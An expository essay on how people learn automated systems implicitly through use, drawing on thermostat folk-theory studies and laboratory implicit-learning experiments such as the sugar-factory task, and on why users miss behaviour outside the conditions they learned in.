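# How people learn automated systems by using them, and why they miss behaviour outside the conditions they learned in

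## How use teaches people a system, and what use cannot teach

People learn to predict an automated system by using it. Someone who has used a thermostat for a winter, or driven for a year in a car that keeps its own distance from the traffic ahead, knows roughly what the machine will do next and can work with it well, often without being able to explain how it works. This knowledge comes from the situations in which they have used the machine. In a situation they have rarely or never met, the machine may behave differently, or behave as before when that no longer helps, and their expectations then fail without warning. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in laboratories since the 1960s. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, examined its failures first in airline cockpits, then in partly automated cars, and more recently among people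 who use software trained on examples, including language models.

### What a user carries in mind

Implicit learning means picking up the regularities of a task through experience, without intending to, and ending up with knowledge that is hard to put into words. Ziori (2023), in *The power of the cognitive unconscious*, gives the usual example of children, who acquire their first language without instruction and cannot describe its structure. Adults do something similar with machines. In one laboratory task, volunteers learned to run a simulated sugar factory better than they could explain it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge a person can state, or at least recognise that they are relying on.

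Researchers still disagree about how unconscious implicit learning is. In *Implicit Learning*, Perruchet (2008) reviewed some forty years of experiments and found no procedure that reliably shows people learning with no conscious knowledge of the material. He was more confident that people can act on what they have learned without deliberately applying it, and this weaker claim is enough for explaining how people use machines.

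A mental model is whatever a person has in mind that lets them predict how a system will behave. The idea owes much to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who compared thought to a calculating machine such as Kelvin's tide predictor in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). The predictor's pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea, but they combine oscillations much as the tide does. In Craik's account, a person thinks by translating outside events into symbols, working on the symbols to produce others, and translating the result back into an event to expect. Anyone with such a "small-scale model" of the world can try out an action mentally before risking it. Craik also recognised that a model must break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it imitates and either has properties the original lacks or lacks some the original has.

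Craik had in mind people such as engineers designing bridges, but ordinary users are less careful. *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by Norman, describes how he saw people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. Their models were incomplete, and they had trouble "running" them mentally to make predictions. They forgot details they had not used for a while and confused similar devices. They also kept up rituals they knew were unnecessary, because pressing an extra button took less effort than thinking. Norman held that a model need not be accurate but must be functional, and that its owner keeps changing it until it gives workable results. After that, the owner no longer has the main reason for changing it.

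His study of calculator users shows that a wrong habit can be sensible. One type of calculator needed two presses of the CLEAR key to empty all its registers, which held numbers. The other types needed no clearing before a new problem. People pressed CLEAR several times on every type so that they didn't have to remember which one needed it. The habit didn't help when a problem required clearing the display partway through. One person balked, unsure whether the key would also erase the stored numbers.

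An implicit model is a mental model that someone has acquired by using a system, and that guides their actions although they have never stated it. The learning conditions are the range of situations in which they acquired it.

Many machines are harder to learn because they have modes. A mode is a state in which the same input has a different effect than in other states. Stanford University's *Modes* (2001) gives the example of a flashlight with a single button. One press turns it on and the next turns it off, so when the flashlight is inside a backpack, nobody can tell what the next press will do. A mode error is an action that would have been right in another mode. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. Airliners' autopilots also have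 modes, and errors there can do far more harm.

### Two theories of the thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, studied home thermostats because many people adjust them more than once a day and no school teaches their use. He interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then 12 people about warmth and thermostats. From their answers he inferred two "folk theories", which are shared theories that people form from everyday experience or conversation.

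In the feedback theory, the thermostat measures the room's temperature, turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and turns it off when the room reaches the setting. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so the thermostat can vary only how long it runs. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap does with water. An informant whom Kempton calls Bill compared the dial to a car's gas pedal, which gives more power the further you push it.

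Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but right, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. Two of his 12 informants held it in full and at least three in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the share who would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which questions came first.

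The valve theory gives surprisingly good advice:

- In colder weather, turn the dial up. Under the feedback theory this should be unnecessary, but in many houses draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms chilly on cold days.
- On coming into a cold house, set the dial high for a while. The furnace will not run any faster, but when the air first reaches the right temperature a person's clothes and the walls are still cold, and so is the person. Overshooting helps, although Kempton had not measured by how much.
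- To save fuel, turn the dial down at night. The advice is right and the reason wrong: a cooler house saves fuel because it loses less heat through its shell.

The better theory can lead people to a worse answer on that last point. One informant's husband, reasoning from feedback, insisted that warming everything up again in the morning would burn more fuel than leaving the dial alone. His account of the thermostat was correct, but he had no account of how houses lose heat.

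Researchers would say that he had part of a structural model, which covers how a system works, whereas a functional model covers only how to use it. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a page of course notes, describes structural models as useful when something breaks down but difficult to acquire from use alone. It is less clear whether having one makes people more watchful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions planted by the researchers. Participants who had watched an explanation of how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had learned only how to use it, yet their letters contained more grammatical errors. An eight-person pilot had found the opposite difference in accepted errors, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

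The valve theory does have drawbacks. People who hold it constantly adjust the dial to balance incoming heat against losses, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. Kempton examined automatic hourly records from 26 New Jersey houses and picked out two. In one, the setting changed at about eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening. In the other, somebody changed it almost every waking hour, and over two years the settings ranged from 61 to 85 °F. He attributed the second pattern to the valve theory, but he could not interview either household, and he conceded that a couple quarrelling over the temperature might produce the same pattern.

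The theory also cannot explain why a furnace would switch itself on, and Bill had heard his parents' furnace do that during the night. When this came up in the interview, he suggested that some more sophisticated thermostats might regulate themselves, and he treated his parents' as a special case instead of giving up his theory. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea of self-regulation and had probably gone back to his old way of using the dial.

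It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which model a person holds. In a later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022) analysed a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. They classed 49% of households as behaving like holders of the feedback theory because these households adjusted the setting when the outdoor temperature changed. But Kempton had derived turning up the heat in cold weather from the *valve* theory, so people holding either theory could make the same adjustment.

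### Why experience leaves the rule open

The user faces the same difficulty with the machine. Suppose a button does its job whenever some condition C holds and does something else when C fails, and C held every time a particular person pressed it. Two rules then fit everything this person has seen: "press, and it works" and "press while C holds, and it works". Both rules predicted every past result with certainty. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them, so even ten thousand such presses would leave the odds between these two rules unchanged.

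C is then a hidden condition, one that affects the system's behaviour but was always or nearly always the same while the user was learning. The evidence does not settle which rule the user adopts. The shorter rule is attractive because there is less to remember, and Norman found people willing to do extra physical work to keep their rules simple.

Laboratory work on implicit learning gives some reason to think that people learn the sample they meet and not the full rules behind it. In one kind of experiment, volunteers study strings of letters generated by hidden rules. Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning", and a colleague argued that learners absorb the rules themselves, because they seemed sensitive to how often pairs of letters occur across all the strings the rules allow. Perruchet, who is a party to this dispute, reports that the result came from flaws in the procedure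 and that learners followed the frequencies of the pairs they had seen. Learning letter strings is very different from learning a heating system, but in both cases nobody shows the learner the cases that would contradict an overly broad rule.

None of this applies to a user who has other sources. They can learn C from a single sentence in a manual or from a colleague. A curious user can also vary the conditions on purpose, but only the ones they think of.

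Usually C is true in nearly all uses, but not in every one. How soon a user discovers this depends on the share of uses, *p*, in which C is false. If uses are independent of each other and *p* stays the same, the chance of meeting no exception in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an exception once in 500 uses on average, about two in three people who have used the system 200 times will never have met it (0.998^200 ≈ 0.67). It takes about 350 uses before a user is more likely than not to have met the exception, and about 1,500 before the chance reaches 95%.

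A thousand such customers will run into the exception about 400 times in total, so a manufacturer that collects reports will know it well, even though about 670 of those customers will never have seen it. A clean record also gives a user little reassurance. Even if the true rate were as high as one in 67, a user would have about a 5% chance of completing 200 uses without meeting the exception.

The independence assumption often fails in practice because conditions come in runs, such as a cold spell or a week of night shifts. If someone uses a system ten times a day for 20 days, and each day C has a one in 500 chance of being false all day and is otherwise true all day, then on average C is still false in one use out of 500. But the person now has only 20 chances to meet the exception, so the probability of missing it rises to 0.998^20, about 0.96. A strict schedule lowers the probability.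 If the exception occurs every 500th use, a person who starts at a random point in the cycle misses it in 200 uses with probability 0.6. Clustering seems more common than a strict schedule, which would make 0.67 an underestimate.

### What the user could see when conditions change

Out-of-context behaviour is what a system does when conditions differ from the learning conditions in a way that affects its behaviour or its fitness for the task. It comes in three kinds, which differ greatly in what the user can notice. The thermostat can illustrate all three.

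The system may follow a rule that the user has never encountered. Many heat pumps have a second stage of electric resistance heating, which the thermostat turns on when the room is more than about 2 °F below the setting. Somebody who learned on an ordinary furnace that turning the dial up a lot does no harm will now turn on this more expensive heat by doing the same. The valve theory is therefore partly true in this house, since the heat doesn't come at the single constant rate that the feedback theory assumes. The user could notice hotter air at the vent, perhaps an indicator light, and eventually a higher bill. The behaviour is part of the design, so a manual can describe it, and the user can reproduce it by turning the dial up again.

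A system may also behave as usual in conditions where that behaviour is unsuitable. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room it is in. If someone lights a wood stove in that room, the furnace stays off and the far bedrooms go cold. A user could watch the thermostat all evening and see nothing unusual, because the only sign of trouble is in the bedrooms.

Lastly, the system may malfunction, meaning that it departs from its design. If a switch sticks and the furnace runs on past the setting, the user can see that the room temperature is well above the number on the dial. But if the sensor reads five degrees low, the displayed temperature still matches the setting, and the user would need a second thermometer to detect the fault. Repair fixes a malfunction, but it would not help with the heat pump or the wood stove, where every part works as intended.

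A user who notices something odd may still misjudge the cause. They may call a technician about a heat pump that is working properly or assume, as Bill did, that a puzzling furnace is especially sophisticated. Users also learn nothing from exceptions they don't notice. If they notice only one in four, the rate of noticed exceptions in the earlier example falls from one in 500 uses to one in 2,000, and the chance of reaching 200 uses without noticing an exception, and so of keeping the simple rule, rises from 0.67 to 0.90.

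## Laboratory studies of control without explanation, 1967–1988

Researchers who study how people use thermostats at home have to guess what each person has experienced. In a laboratory, psychologists can write the rule a system follows, record every encounter a person has with it, and compare how the person operates the system with what they can say about it.

### Letter strings

Reber's 1967 experiments used a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. To make a string, you enter the diagram and follow the arrows to an exit, writing down each letter as you go. Only strings that can be made this way are legal. In a grammar that Reber used some years later, as Perruchet describes it, MTTV and VXVRXVT are legal, but MXVT is not because M never leads to X.

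Participants first memorised legal strings of letters. Reber told them only afterwards that rules governed the order of the letters, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit Learning: Below the Subjective Threshold* that participants got 69% right, where guessing would give 50%. Somebody could get that score by knowing the answer for 38% of the strings and guessing the rest. Participants also showed a sign of learning before they were told about the rules, as they memorised new legal strings more easily the more strings they had already studied.

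People in these experiments typically cannot state the rules. Reber asked participants in several later studies for their introspections and concluded, without testing it formally, that they could put a small but solid part of their knowledge into words. Allen and Reber found in 1980 that the knowledge was durable, since people still sorted strings better than chance two years after studying a grammar for 10 to 15 minutes.

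A letter string does not react to the person reading it, however, whereas someone using a machine affects what it does next.

### The sugar factory

Donald Broadbent, a psychologist at Oxford, reported in 1977 that people who practised controlling a simulated system became reasonably good at it but were "surprisingly poor" at answering questions about it. The best-known demonstration of this is in Berry and Broadbent's *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). In one of their tasks, participants managed a sugar factory on a computer. On each trial they chose how many workers to employ, then saw how much sugar the factory produced.

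Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, give the rule as

P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1) + ε

where P(t) is the new output, P(t−1) the previous output, W(t) the workforce just chosen, and ε a random −1, 0 or +1, each equally likely. Workforce and output both run from 1 to 12, in hundreds of workers and thousands of tons. If the formula gives less than 1 the output is 1, and if it gives more than 12 the output is 12.

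Without the random term, the old and new outputs add up to twice the workforce, so the workforce is the midpoint between them. Suppose the output is 6 and the manager wants 8. A workforce of 7 achieves this, since 2 × 7 − 6 = 8. If the manager then keeps the workforce at 7, as seems natural after getting the right result, the output drops back to 6, since 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. Using 7 a third time brings it up to 8 again. With a constant workforce, the output alternates above and below that figure indefinitely. To hold the output at 8, the manager must switch to a workforce of 8 after reaching it.

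Berry and Broadbent chose a rule of this kind so that nobody could hit the target by luck and stay there by typing the same number. Repeating whatever worked last time, a habit that works with many devices, also fails here because the same action has a different effect depending on the previous output. This is similar to the way a button's effect depends on the mode, except that here the previous output is on the screen.

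The usual target was 9,000 tons, which is hard to reach exactly. Doubling a whole number gives an even number, so without noise an even output leads to another even output unless it falls to the lower limit. From an output of 6, reaching 9 would take a workforce of 7.5. The random term moves the output between odd and even values, but it also makes some correct choices miss the target. The experimenters therefore counted 8, 9 and 10 as hits, without telling participants.

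Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, reran the first 1984 experiment with 38 students, each of whom had two blocks of 30 trials. The students averaged about 8 hits in the first block and 9 in the second, somewhat fewer than in 1984, and the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. A person choosing workforces at random would get about 4 hits in 30, and one who knew the equation and used it perfectly would get about 25, because the noise makes some misses unavoidable. The students clearly did better than chance, but "control" in this literature often means hitting the target on only about a third of trials.

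Berry and Broadbent also used a task in which participants typed their side of a conversation with a "computer person". Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, describes a version with twelve attitudes ranging from Very Rude to Loving. The participant picked an attitude, the computer person responded with one, and the participant tried to bring it to a particular attitude, such as Very Friendly, and keep it there. The underlying equation was the same as in the factory task.

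When Berry and Broadbent asked people to write down how they had reached the target, many left the question blank and protested that they could not put it into words. Others wrote that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar output, which is true but too general to be useful. In a written questionnaire, people had to make predictions instead. For one question, they were given a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and had to predict the next output if the workforce changed to 900. Without noise, the rule gives 12,000 tons.

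Across three experiments Berry and Broadbent varied practice, instruction and talking aloud, and measured both the control score and the questionnaire score:

- Practice improved control and had no effect on the answers to the questions.
- Verbal instruction about how the system worked improved the answers and had no effect on control.
- Talking aloud during the task had no effect on either score when people did it without the instruction.
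- Instruction combined with talking aloud did improve control.

These results suggest that a sentence in a manual may not be enough to correct an implicit model. People who had received the relevant information could use it to answer questions, but they did not act on it until they had to speak while they worked. Perhaps speaking forced them to apply the instruction to each decision, but the experiment alone cannot establish this.

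The relation between the two scores attracted the most attention. People who controlled the system better tended to answer questions about it less well. Nine of the ten correlations that Berry and Broadbent calculated across their experimental conditions were negative, but only one of the nine was statistically significant by itself. The average of all ten was also significant. This is modest support for a trade-off between controlling a system and being able to describe it, and Buchner and colleagues later proposed an explanation that doesn't require one.

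Practice can improve people's control of a factory without improving their answers to questions about it, partly because control does not require predicting what every workforce will do. In 1986 Broadbent and two colleagues suggested that people might be filling in something like a look-up table that linked each situation they had met to a response. A person could learn to choose 7 when output was 6, and 8 when output was 8, without noticing that both entries follow from one rule. Such a table would work well as long as the same situations kept returning, but it would have no entry for a situation the person had never met.

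In her 1984 doctoral thesis, Berry tried questions closer to the job. She gave people a set of figures and asked which workforce they should choose next to reach the target. They answered no better than chance, even though they had been making that decision on every trial. What they had learned was tied so closely to running the factory that they did not apply it to the same problem on paper.

### Sequences of lights

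People also learn what usually comes next. In a 1987 experiment by Nissen and Bullemer, a light appeared at one of four positions on a monitor, and participants pressed the key beneath it. The positions followed a repeating cycle of ten for some participants and were random for others. Reaction times fell rapidly only for participants given the cycle, and these participants slowed down substantially when the sequence became random. General practice at pressing keys would not explain the slowdown, since the keys and lights had not changed.

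Willingham, Nissen and Bullemer used the task again in 1989 and asked participants afterwards what they had noticed. Those who had noticed no pattern, or could correctly give at most three of its positions, had still become almost 100 milliseconds faster, compared with about 200 for those who could reproduce the whole sequence. Dienes and Berry point out that knowing even three positions might speed a person up considerably, so the first group's improvement may not have been wholly unconscious. The learning also took effort, since Nissen and Bullemer found that it disappeared when people did a demanding memory task at the same time.

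An experiment by Lewicki, Czyzewska and Hoffman, also from 1987, more closely resembles using a machine whose behaviour changes. Participants pressed a button to indicate which quarter of a screen contained a target digit. On six trials out of seven the digit appeared alone. On the seventh it was hidden among 35 others, and its location depended on where it had been on four of the previous six. Participants improved slowly but steadily. When Lewicki and his colleagues moved the hidden digit to the quarter diagonally opposite the one the earlier trials predicted, performance became much worse. Other people, given as much time as they wanted, failed to work out which trials mattered. Breaking the rule could therefore slow participants who would have had great difficulty finding it, let alone stating it.

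The most detailed record comes from Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences*. They told six people that the experiment was about the effect of practice on motor performance. Each person completed 60,000 recorded trials over 20 sessions, responding to a light that appeared at one of six positions. A finite-state grammar determined the position, except on 15% of trials, when the computer substituted a random one. The substitutions made the sequence harder to memorise and let Cleeremans and McClelland compare responses to expected and unexpected positions throughout training.

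Everyone got faster, and the gap between response times to expected and unexpected positions widened over the sessions. People also began to use more of the preceding positions. Cleeremans and McClelland tested this by comparing sequences of three positions that differed only in the first. In the first eight sessions, people responded 11 milliseconds faster to a position that the whole sequence predicted than to one it ruled out. In the last eight, they responded 23 milliseconds faster. Even at the end, there was no sign that they used the fourth position back.

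In interviews afterwards, all six participants said they had noticed that the light often alternated between two positions, and five could name the two pairs involved. They thought the sequence was otherwise random. They sometimes tried to use the alternations to predict where the light would appear next, but felt this made them slower and less accurate. Their reaction times reflected much more of the sequence's structure than they could report.

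Cleeremans and McClelland also modelled how such learning might work. They trained a small neural network to predict the next element in a sequence from the current element and a copy of the network's own previous internal state. The network contained no stated rules, and it came to retain earlier elements only so far as they helped its predictions. It had trouble when an early element began to matter only several steps later, because retaining that element did not improve the predictions in between. If people learn in a similar way, they will have difficulty connecting an early setting with an effect that appears much later.

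### Salient relations and the two modes of learning

People can explain some systems they have learned to control. Berry and Broadbent proposed that this depends on how salient, or obvious, the relation between action and result is. In *The Combination of Explicit and Implicit Learning Processes in Task Control* (1987), they had people manage the sugar factory's output while staying on good terms with its union, a job that involved both obvious and less obvious relations. Participants could answer questions about the obvious relations but had difficulty with the less obvious ones.

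The following year they compared two versions of the computer person that differed only in which of the participant's inputs determined its response. The response was that input plus a constant and a little noise. The salient version used the input just entered, and the non-salient version used the one before it. If the constant is −2, a participant who enters 9 and then 5 gets a response to the 5 of about 3 in the salient version and about 7 in the non-salient version. If the participant keeps entering 9, both versions settle at about 7, so steady use does not reveal whether the response is delayed.

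After a first set of trials, Berry and Broadbent told half the participants that it might help to work out how the computer person's responses depended on their own. This advice improved performance on the salient version and worsened it on the non-salient one. Reber had found a similar pattern with letter strings. In 1976, people he told to look for rules later sorted strings less accurately than people who only memorised them. In a 1980 experiment, he and his colleagues presented the strings in an order that made the grammar easier to see, and the people told to look for rules did better. Deliberate search seems to help when a person has a good chance of finding the rule, but otherwise it may lead them to act on a wrong one.

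In the 1988 study, Berry and Broadbent also tested whether practice on one task helped with another. They used two computer people and two transport systems, one with buses and one with trains, all governed by the same non-salient equation. Practice with one computer person helped with the other, and practice with one transport system helped with the other, but practice did not carry over between a person and a transport system. Since the equation never changed, people's learning must have been tied to what the task looked like. Telling them about the critical relationship between two similar tasks reduced the benefit of practice.

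By 1988, Broadbent and his colleagues believed that people learn in two modes, which Hayes and Broadbent called the S-mode and the U-mode. S-mode learning is selective and effortful, and people can report its results. In the U-mode, a person passively and unselectively picks up which events and features occur together. Berry and Broadbent equated the two modes with explicit and implicit learning. A stronger version of the idea was that the modes interfere with each other, so that learning to control a system makes a person worse at describing it. The negative correlations of 1984 suggested this, as did the harm done by the advice to search and by the hint about similar tasks.

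Hayes and Broadbent tested the distinction by changing the system without warning. Participants first learned to interact with a computer person whose response was about two steps below their input, and then the response changed to about two steps above it. The change disrupted people on the non-salient version but not on the salient one. Hayes and Broadbent reasoned that people who knew the relation explicitly could revise it, and that a second task that occupied their memory should remove that advantage. People given a second task did learn the reversed relation more easily in the non-salient version than in the salient one, but later researchers could not reproduce this result. They did find again that, without a second task, people coped better with the reversal when the relation was salient, although that may only mean that the non-salient version was harder.

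## Disputes over what was learned and whether it was unconscious, from 1988

The theory of two learning modes made claims about what people learn and whether they are conscious of it, and critics found problems with both. The dispute over what people learn matters more to those who use machines, because what they have learned determines which situations they can handle.

### Remembering what worked

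Dienes and Fahey's *The role of specific instances in controlling a dynamic system* (1995) was the main test of Broadbent's idea of a look-up table. On the instance account, people learn to run the sugar factory by remembering single cases, or instances, such as "output was 8, I employed 8, and it worked". When a situation returns, they repeat the action that worked in it.

Suppose a manager is aiming for 9 and accepts anything from 8 to 10. Without noise, each new output is twice the workforce minus the previous output.

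1. The output is 6. The manager employs 6, the output stays at 6, and there is no success to store.
2. The manager employs 7 and the output rises to 8. The manager stores "at 6, employ 7".
3. The manager employs 7 again and the output falls back to 6. The stored case now applies, and using it returns the output to 8.
4. This time the manager employs 8, and the output stays at 8. The manager stores "at 8, employ 8".

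These two cases are enough to hold the output at 8 indefinitely. They also cover some small disturbances. If the output slips to 5, the nearest case is "at 6, employ 7", and a workforce of 7 brings the output to 9.

Now suppose the output drops to 2, a level this manager has never encountered. A workforce of 5 or 6 would bring it to 8 or 10. But the nearest stored case is "at 6, employ 7", and employing 7 sends the output to its maximum of 12. Someone who knew the general rule, to choose a workforce halfway between the present output and the target, would get this right the first time. Broadbent and his colleagues supposed that people use whichever entry best matches the present situation. If so, a manager in an unfamiliar situation still has an action in mind, and may have no sign that the match is poor.

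After training people on the factory, Dienes and Fahey gave them hypothetical situations and asked which workforce they would choose next. Some situations were new to the participant, and others had come up in training, where the participant had handled them either well or badly. According to the summary in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* (1998), participants did better than chance only on situations they had previously handled well. They tended to repeat their earlier response to those situations, and did so less often in situations they had handled badly. If they had simply preferred certain numbers, they would have repeated their responses in both cases.

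This helps to explain why the people in Berry's thesis could not choose workforces on paper, since many of her questions would have described situations they had never met. In 1989, Marescaux, Luc and Karnas had already taken some of their questions from each participant's own session, and participants answered those better than questions with made-up histories. According to Dienes and Berry, when a participant's earlier response had been correct, the participant repeated it 57% of the time.

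People do not always learn this way. Dienes and Fahey also used the two computer people, one responding to the participant's latest input and the other to the input before it. People who had practised with the first could deal with situations they had never seen, which suggests that they had found a rule, but those who had practised with the second could not. Yet participants could solve both versions by entering Friendly every time, because the target was Polite and the response was two steps below the relevant input. On average, people were on target in 6.5 trials out of 10 with the first computer person and 4.9 with the second.

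### Why good controllers see less of the system

Buchner and Funke (1993), in *Finite-state Automata*, proposed a way to describe what somebody knows about a machine. A finite-state machine has a limited number of states, and a table gives the next state for every combination of present state and input. They described a user's knowledge as a personal copy of this table, which may have gaps and wrong entries. Some machines have states that look identical from outside. In their example, a ticket machine does not display how much money it has received, so each coin changes its state while the display stays the same.

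The sugar factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, which form a table of 144 cells. Buchner and colleagues noticed that Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire, which asked people to predict the next output, in effect sampled cells from the whole table. Good managers spend most of their time near the target and see few other cells, while poor managers may see many. Poor managers could therefore answer more questions because they had seen more of the table, and explaining their scores would not require two learning modes that interfere with each other.

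They expected this pattern only at an intermediate stage of learning. A person who has learned almost nothing will do badly at both controlling the system and answering questions about it, and someone who has worked out the equation will do well at both.

In the first experiment, the 38 students met about 20 different transitions per block, with individual counts ranging from 9 to 28. They then answered 12 questions and got five right on average. In the first block, the number of different transitions students met was unrelated to how well they controlled the factory. In the second block, students who met fewer different transitions were on target more often, and those who met more answered more questions correctly.

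The second experiment tested the effect of variety directly. About 80 students had three blocks of 20 trials and then answered 24 questions. Half kept the same target throughout, while the others had a new target in each block. Buchner and colleagues expected the students with changing targets to see more of the table and so answer better. The table below gives the correlations from both experiments, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

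| Relation between | First experiment, all 38 | First experiment, middle 28 | Second experiment, same target | Second experiment, changing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different transitions met and time on target | −0.40* | −0.67* | −0.47* | −0.20 |
| Different transitions met and correct answers | 0.37* | 0.64* | 0.33* | −0.22 |
| Time on target and correct answers | −0.10 | −0.73* | −0.21 | 0.00 |

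The "middle 28" are the students left after a statistical procedure separated out ten who mostly did very well or very badly at both tasks. The negative relationship between their two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure used those same scores to sort the students. Removing people who are good or bad at both tasks tends to make the remaining scores look like a trade-off. In the full groups, the correlation between control and correct answers was never significantly negative.

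As intended, the students with changing targets met more different transitions, 39.5 on average against 31.1 for the others. But they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 against 9.7, and were on target less often in the final block. Over 60 trials, they had met each transition about 1.5 times on average, and the other group about 1.9 times. Buchner and colleagues concluded that there had been too many single transitions to memorise.

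The students with changing targets did learn a general rule about the system's extremes. Employing 1,200 workers always gives the maximum output (apart from noise), and employing 100 always gives the minimum, whatever the output was before. They could use this rule to answer questions about transitions they had never met. They got 38% of those questions right, but only 27% of the questions about transitions they had met. Students with a constant target did better on transitions they had met, getting 47% right compared with 38% for unmet ones.

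So the explanation works best for people who pursue one goal, and even there the evidence is partly correlational. In the first experiment, students who met more transitions also took longer over each trial, so they may simply have thought harder. When the experimenters increased the variety themselves, people did not answer questions any better.

The other half of the argument is more secure. On each trial spent near the target, a manager does not see what happens elsewhere. The earlier calculation of how long a user is likely to go without meeting an exception used a fixed share of uses in which the hidden condition fails, but skill can lower that share if the condition depends partly on the user's actions. If a clumsy user gets the system into an unusual state once in 500 uses and a skilled user once in 2,000, the chance of completing 200 uses without seeing that state is 0.67 for the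 clumsy user and 0.90 for the skilled one. Skill makes no difference to conditions such as the weather, which both users meet equally often.

### When the rule or the goal changes

The instance account predicts that people will have trouble when a system changes its rule without notice, because someone relying on remembered cases has to replace them one by one. Hayes and Broadbent's computer person made such a change in 1988, when its responses switched from two steps below the participant's input to two steps above it. Before the switch, a participant who wanted Polite would have entered Friendly. Afterwards, Friendly produced Affectionate, and the right input was Cool.

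In 1993 Green and Shanks tested Hayes and Broadbent's claim that a second task takes away people's advantage on the undelayed version, where the relation is easy to see. They found that the advantage remained. Sanderson had found a difference in the same direction in 1990, though it was not statistically significant. Green and Shanks argued that the delayed version is just harder, so one way of learning could produce all these results. Dienes and Berry accepted that the undelayed version might be easier to learn even through an implicit process.

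Whichever theory is right, the change disrupted people who had learned the delayed version. That result is more useful to a user than settling the theoretical dispute. These studies do not show that people without an explicit rule are especially good at adapting.

Transfer experiments gave mixed results. In 1991 Berry had people watch somebody else operate the factory or talk to the computer person whose responses were delayed, and this did not improve their own performance afterwards. In a follow-up, some participants made the decisions while the experimenter typed them, and others typed the experimenter's decisions. Neither group did well when they later had to do both jobs, although those who made the decisions had been as successful at the time as people who did everything themselves. Watching did help when the computer person responded immediately. Dienes and Fahey found that people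 could also learn with bar charts on a screen and then answer spoken questions, or the reverse, with no measurable loss. Small changes in what a person has to do can apparently matter more than a change from sight to hearing.

The strongest challenge to the instance account comes from Fum and Stocco, who switched some people's goal from 3,000 tons to 9,000 and other people's from 9,000 to 3,000. A stored action that led to 9,000 is useless for reaching 3,000, so on the instance account people should have had to start again after the switch.

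People who had practised at a target of 9,000 averaged 12.8 hits in their first block at 3,000, compared with 9.4 for beginners in the same experiment. In a separate experiment, people averaged 13.2 hits in their second block at 3,000. Practice at 3,000 also gave some benefit at 9,000, where people with that practice averaged 8.7 hits and beginners averaged 6.9.

Fum and Stocco propose that people have a few crude strategies and gradually favour those that succeed more often. They may repeat their last choice, repeat it only after a hit, pick a workforce close to the target number, or jump up or down when they miss. A computer model that learned only how often such strategies succeeded came close to the human scores. Their proposal could also explain why watching does not help, since observers never find out how well their own strategies work.

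Crude strategies can do well in this task. Five of the 38 students in Buchner and colleagues' first experiment said it was important to keep the workforce near 900 for a target of 9,000. In a simulation, always employing exactly 900 gave an average of 10.3 hits in 30, compared with the students' 9.1 in their second block. A person can therefore reach the usual level of "control" without considering how the factory responds.

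These results are evidence against a store that contains only successful actions for a particular goal, but weaker evidence against one that also keeps failures. A manager who remembers that employing 5 at an output of 8 once reduced the output to 2 would find that memory useful if the target changed to 3.

The experiments also show that learning depends on what people regard as success. Fum and Stocco told one group of students to produce exactly 6,000 tons and another to keep output between 5,000 and 7,000, then scored both by the wider range. The second group scored more hits in the last 40 trials, 10.0 against 7.7. Outside the laboratory, a user who has not noticed an action's side effect may count the action as a success, and would be more inclined to repeat it each time it seemed to work.

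Under either theory, what users have learned helps them little in unfamiliar conditions. On the instance account they lack a suitable case, and on Fum and Stocco's account they favour a strategy because it worked under the old conditions. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, likewise describes people who control a system successfully while knowing only which actions are appropriate. It reports that such knowledge is less effective on new problems than knowledge of the system's structure, and that people are more likely to gain structural knowledge when they are taught principles and shown more than the minimum information.

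### Tests of whether the knowledge is unconscious

Researchers originally called this knowledge implicit because people had difficulty explaining what they did. In 1989, Stanley and three colleagues measured this difficulty by having learners stop after each block of ten trials and write instructions for somebody else. Instructions written when a learner suddenly improved did not help the person who received them. Learners wrote useful instructions only about four blocks later. In another study from the same year, researchers turned people's stated methods into computer programs, and for about a third of participants the program did at least as well as they had.

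Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that a failure to explain proves little. They proposed two conditions that a test must satisfy before a poor score on it can count as evidence of unconscious knowledge:

- The *information criterion* requires the test to ask for the same knowledge that produced the performance.
- The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test to pick up all of the relevant conscious knowledge, including fragments that a person holds with little confidence and would not mention unprompted.

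Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire may fail the information criterion because its questions were about what the factory would do next, and a manager can choose well without being able to predict that. Asking people an open-ended question about their method may fail the sensitivity criterion. After reviewing experiments on implicit learning, Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning.

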